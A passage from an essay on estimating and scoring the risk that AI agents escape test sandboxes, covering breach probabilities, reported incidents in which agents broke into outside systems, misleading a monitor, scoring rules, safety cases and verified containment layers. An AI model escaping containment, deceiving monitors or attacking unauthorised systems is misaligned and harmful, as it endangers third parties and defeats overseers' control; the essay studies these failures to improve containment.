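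The best single estimate is higher than the middle figure of 0.8%. If the low, middle and high values are equally likely and the factors vary independently, the average chance of a breach is about 4%. If all three factors rise and fall together, the average is about 15%. The factors are probably linked to some extent, because a more capable model should be better both at finding holes and at misleading a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did.

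Security tests are different because the model's task is to attack something. If an attempt is certain, the same table gives a chance of breach between 0.5% and 48%, with a middle value of 8%. The ability to stop an agent in time then has the widest range and becomes the most important factor.

The 2026 incidents point to the upper part of that range. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, agents got out of security test environments, or found them open, and neither company stopped them before they broke into other people's systems. A developer running thousands of such tests on its best models would therefore need strong evidence to claim that the chance of a containment failure over a whole year is below 10%.

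Better precautions could provide that evidence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks make an escape less likely and help to measure how likely it is. A monitor that ends the run when an agent goes out of bounds improves the chance of stopping it.

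Other precautions reduce attempts. Testers should confirm that a task has a solution, because agents often look for another way when it does not. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second may be false, and a model that finds a connection can conclude that the internet it sees is part of the simulation. There is some evidence that clearer limits help. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

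### One breach in 23,500 runs

Anthropic's first count covered 141,006 test runs, and Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. If every run had that chance independently, the chance of at least one breach would be 4% over 1,000 runs and 99.8% over 141,006. A low rate per run therefore doesn't make a breach unlikely for a company that runs so many tests.

The runs were not independent either. Four of the six attacked the same organisation, and all six depended on the same misunderstanding about internet access. btw.media warns that a percentage calculated from this count would be falsely precise, because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity, and because Anthropic was searching old records rather than running an experiment to measure a rate.

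Suppose a company has 100 test environments and runs 1,000 tests in each. Someone has left one environment connected to the internet, and six of its 1,000 runs end in a break-in. The overall rate is six in 100,000. That is too low for the open environment, where another 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce another break-in, and too high for the 99 sealed ones, where this kind of break-in cannot happen.

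Clustering also makes a clean record look stronger than it is. If all 100,000 runs had passed without a breach, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at about one in 33,000 per run. But the company would have had at most 100 separate chances to discover a badly configured environment, so the upper bound on the probability of that mistake would be about 3% per environment. If one contractor had set up all 100 in the same way, 3% would be too low.

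### What a scorable claim has to say

A claim about containment can be scored only if people agree beforehand on what would count against it. It has to name the event, the period, the model, the number of runs, the threat model and an expiry date. A developer could write, for example:

> There is a 5% chance that an agent based on model M will make an unauthorised connection outside its test network between January 1 and June 30, 2027, during at most 50,000 security tests. The estimate covers any method the model finds, including unknown software flaws, but not deliberate release by staff. It expires on June 30, or earlier if we retrain the model or change the sandbox.

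Even one of the clearest public arguments falls short of this. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent a total of about four person-months on the case and considered it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a model.

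But the safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to part of the company or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also needed to explain what behaviour would make it invalid, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked. An expiry date would partly solve this problem.

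Someone also has to find out whether the event occurred. Anthropic did not notice its January break-in until August. Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law, so the public depends on companies to disclose such events voluntarily. Anyone making a claim should therefore state who will check the records and when.

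### The Brier score

Once enough claims have reached their end dates, the Brier score measures how good the probabilities were. It is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In its usual form, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *p* is the stated probability:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better.

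| Stated chance of a breach | Score if there is no breach | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating or playing down the danger therefore worsens the score.

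The Brier score is a poor tool for rare events. An evaluator who says 1% and one who says one in a million get almost the same score whether or not a breach occurs, even though the first estimate is 10,000 times the second. If the true chance of a breach is 1% per claim, evaluators would need about 300 completed claims to have a 95% chance of seeing even one breach, but developers issue only a few ratings a year.

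Predictions about more frequent events would be easier to score. A developer could predict how many of its next 100 test environments will have a configuration mistake, or how often a monitor will raise an alert within an hour of a staged escape. Anthropic found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising any outside system, so there are plenty of near misses to predict. An evaluator who predicts these badly deserves less trust on catastrophes, though predicting them well would not prove that the evaluator can judge catastrophic risks.

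Few claims can currently be scored. Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and AISI made ratings and isolation claims in 2025 and 2026 that later events tested, but none of those claims came with a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and rated every one below 25% for how well it defined the risk the company would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

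### Numbers or words?

One reader may take Bowman and colleagues' rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to mean 1%, and another 0.01%, so both can agree with the rating while their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Murray and colleagues argue that using numbers exposes such disagreements and makes mistakes easier to spot. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten and the damage does not rise, reviewers know that something was wrong with the model. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

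The argument for using words is that a numerical probability implies knowledge that nobody has. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites the complaint that machine-learning researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. Numbers from safety tests can also mislead if readers take them as probabilities of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. They recommend calling such a rate an "observed frequency", since it depends on the questions in the test and is not the probability of harm in real use. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is also an observed frequency.

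This is a good argument against single figures with decimal places, but a weaker one against ranges. Anyone who decides to release a model because the risk is "low" has already judged that the risk is below some level. Writing "between 0.1% and 5% over the next year" makes that judgement explicit without making it less certain. FIRST's forecast of software flaws for 2026 was also more useful because it included a range.

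A probability estimate can still do harm if a company quotes it without the reasoning behind it or treats it as a target. The best practice is to publish a verbal rating such as "low" together with the probability range and the reasoning behind it, so that readers can see what the company means by the word.

### Confidence in safety cases

One proposal is to attach a probability to each part of a safety case and calculate the confidence in the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to asking how often a weather forecaster is right. Someone who hears a forecast of "sunny" also wants to know how often such forecasts come true, for example 95% of the time.

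They tried the method on a small piece of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That piece had seven components, all of which had to be true. To have 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. With 100 such components, 99.3% confidence in each would leave only about 50% confidence in the conclusion.

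This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them fails. Separate arguments for the same conclusion would help, as they did for CERN's collider. But Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for judgements about uncertain future events. They found the exercise useful mostly because it improved the safety case. They also used language models in place of the experts to make the estimates reproducible, though reproducible estimates may still be wrong.

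Time is probably not the main obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying such a method to a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take 13 to 26 hours. But they assume that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes on average, which seems far too short for something like a study of how a company trained its model.

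*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) suggests a simpler rule, that a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Under this rule, even excellent evidence about a hypervisor couldn't support a strong claim of containment if nobody had checked whether the machine was offline. The rule doesn't give a probability, but it would have drawn attention to the fault in Anthropic's tests.

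The people who rely on a safety case also have to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening the old assumption that a good safety case shows its makers understood the system. Readers could not tell from a precise confidence figure whether the makers had that understanding.

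### Quantitative risk models

Murray and colleagues instead model the path from a dangerous ability to actual harm. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to show how the results are spread. This is a more careful version of the calculation in the table of three factors.

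Murray and colleagues have tested the method most extensively on cybercrime, where there are years of records of attacks and losses. They also intend it for loss of control over AI, but experts have very little evidence to draw on there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts do not agree on how likely loss of control is, and calls for researchers to estimate how likely each promising control method is to succeed.

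Some researchers try to fill the gap with simulations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a score based on a model's behaviour can predict failures in contained scenarios, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. Such scores could help estimate the chance of an attempt, the most uncertain factor in the example. But nobody yet knows how well a rate measured in a simulation predicts behaviour outside it, a problem Anthropic also met when testing its later models.

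### Formally verified containment layers

A mathematical proof could reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, whatever the model's abilities. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file, carries out only the actions its policy permits. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's intentions and holds for any actions the framework recognises, requested in any order.

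The method was tested on PocketFlow, a very small framework with an interface of only four kinds of action. The proved policy lets an agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. A computer checked each part of the proof in under three seconds. Unlike a clean test record, this proof will not go out of date when a more capable model arrives.

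The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. The proof does not cover the sandbox, the operating system's kernel, the hardware, side channels or timing. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it. They recommend using a sandbox as well as the verified layer.

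The policy can also be wrong or incomplete. Moon and Varshney had language models write much of the formal description, and in one experiment the description left out an action that mattered. The rule about that action was then true only because the action was never recorded. The description still passed all three of their quality checks, and the proof succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in human-written specifications nine years earlier.

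A verified layer suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a folder of documents. It would have helped much less in the incidents of 2026, because an agent in a security test needs a general command line. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than whatever confines that command line.
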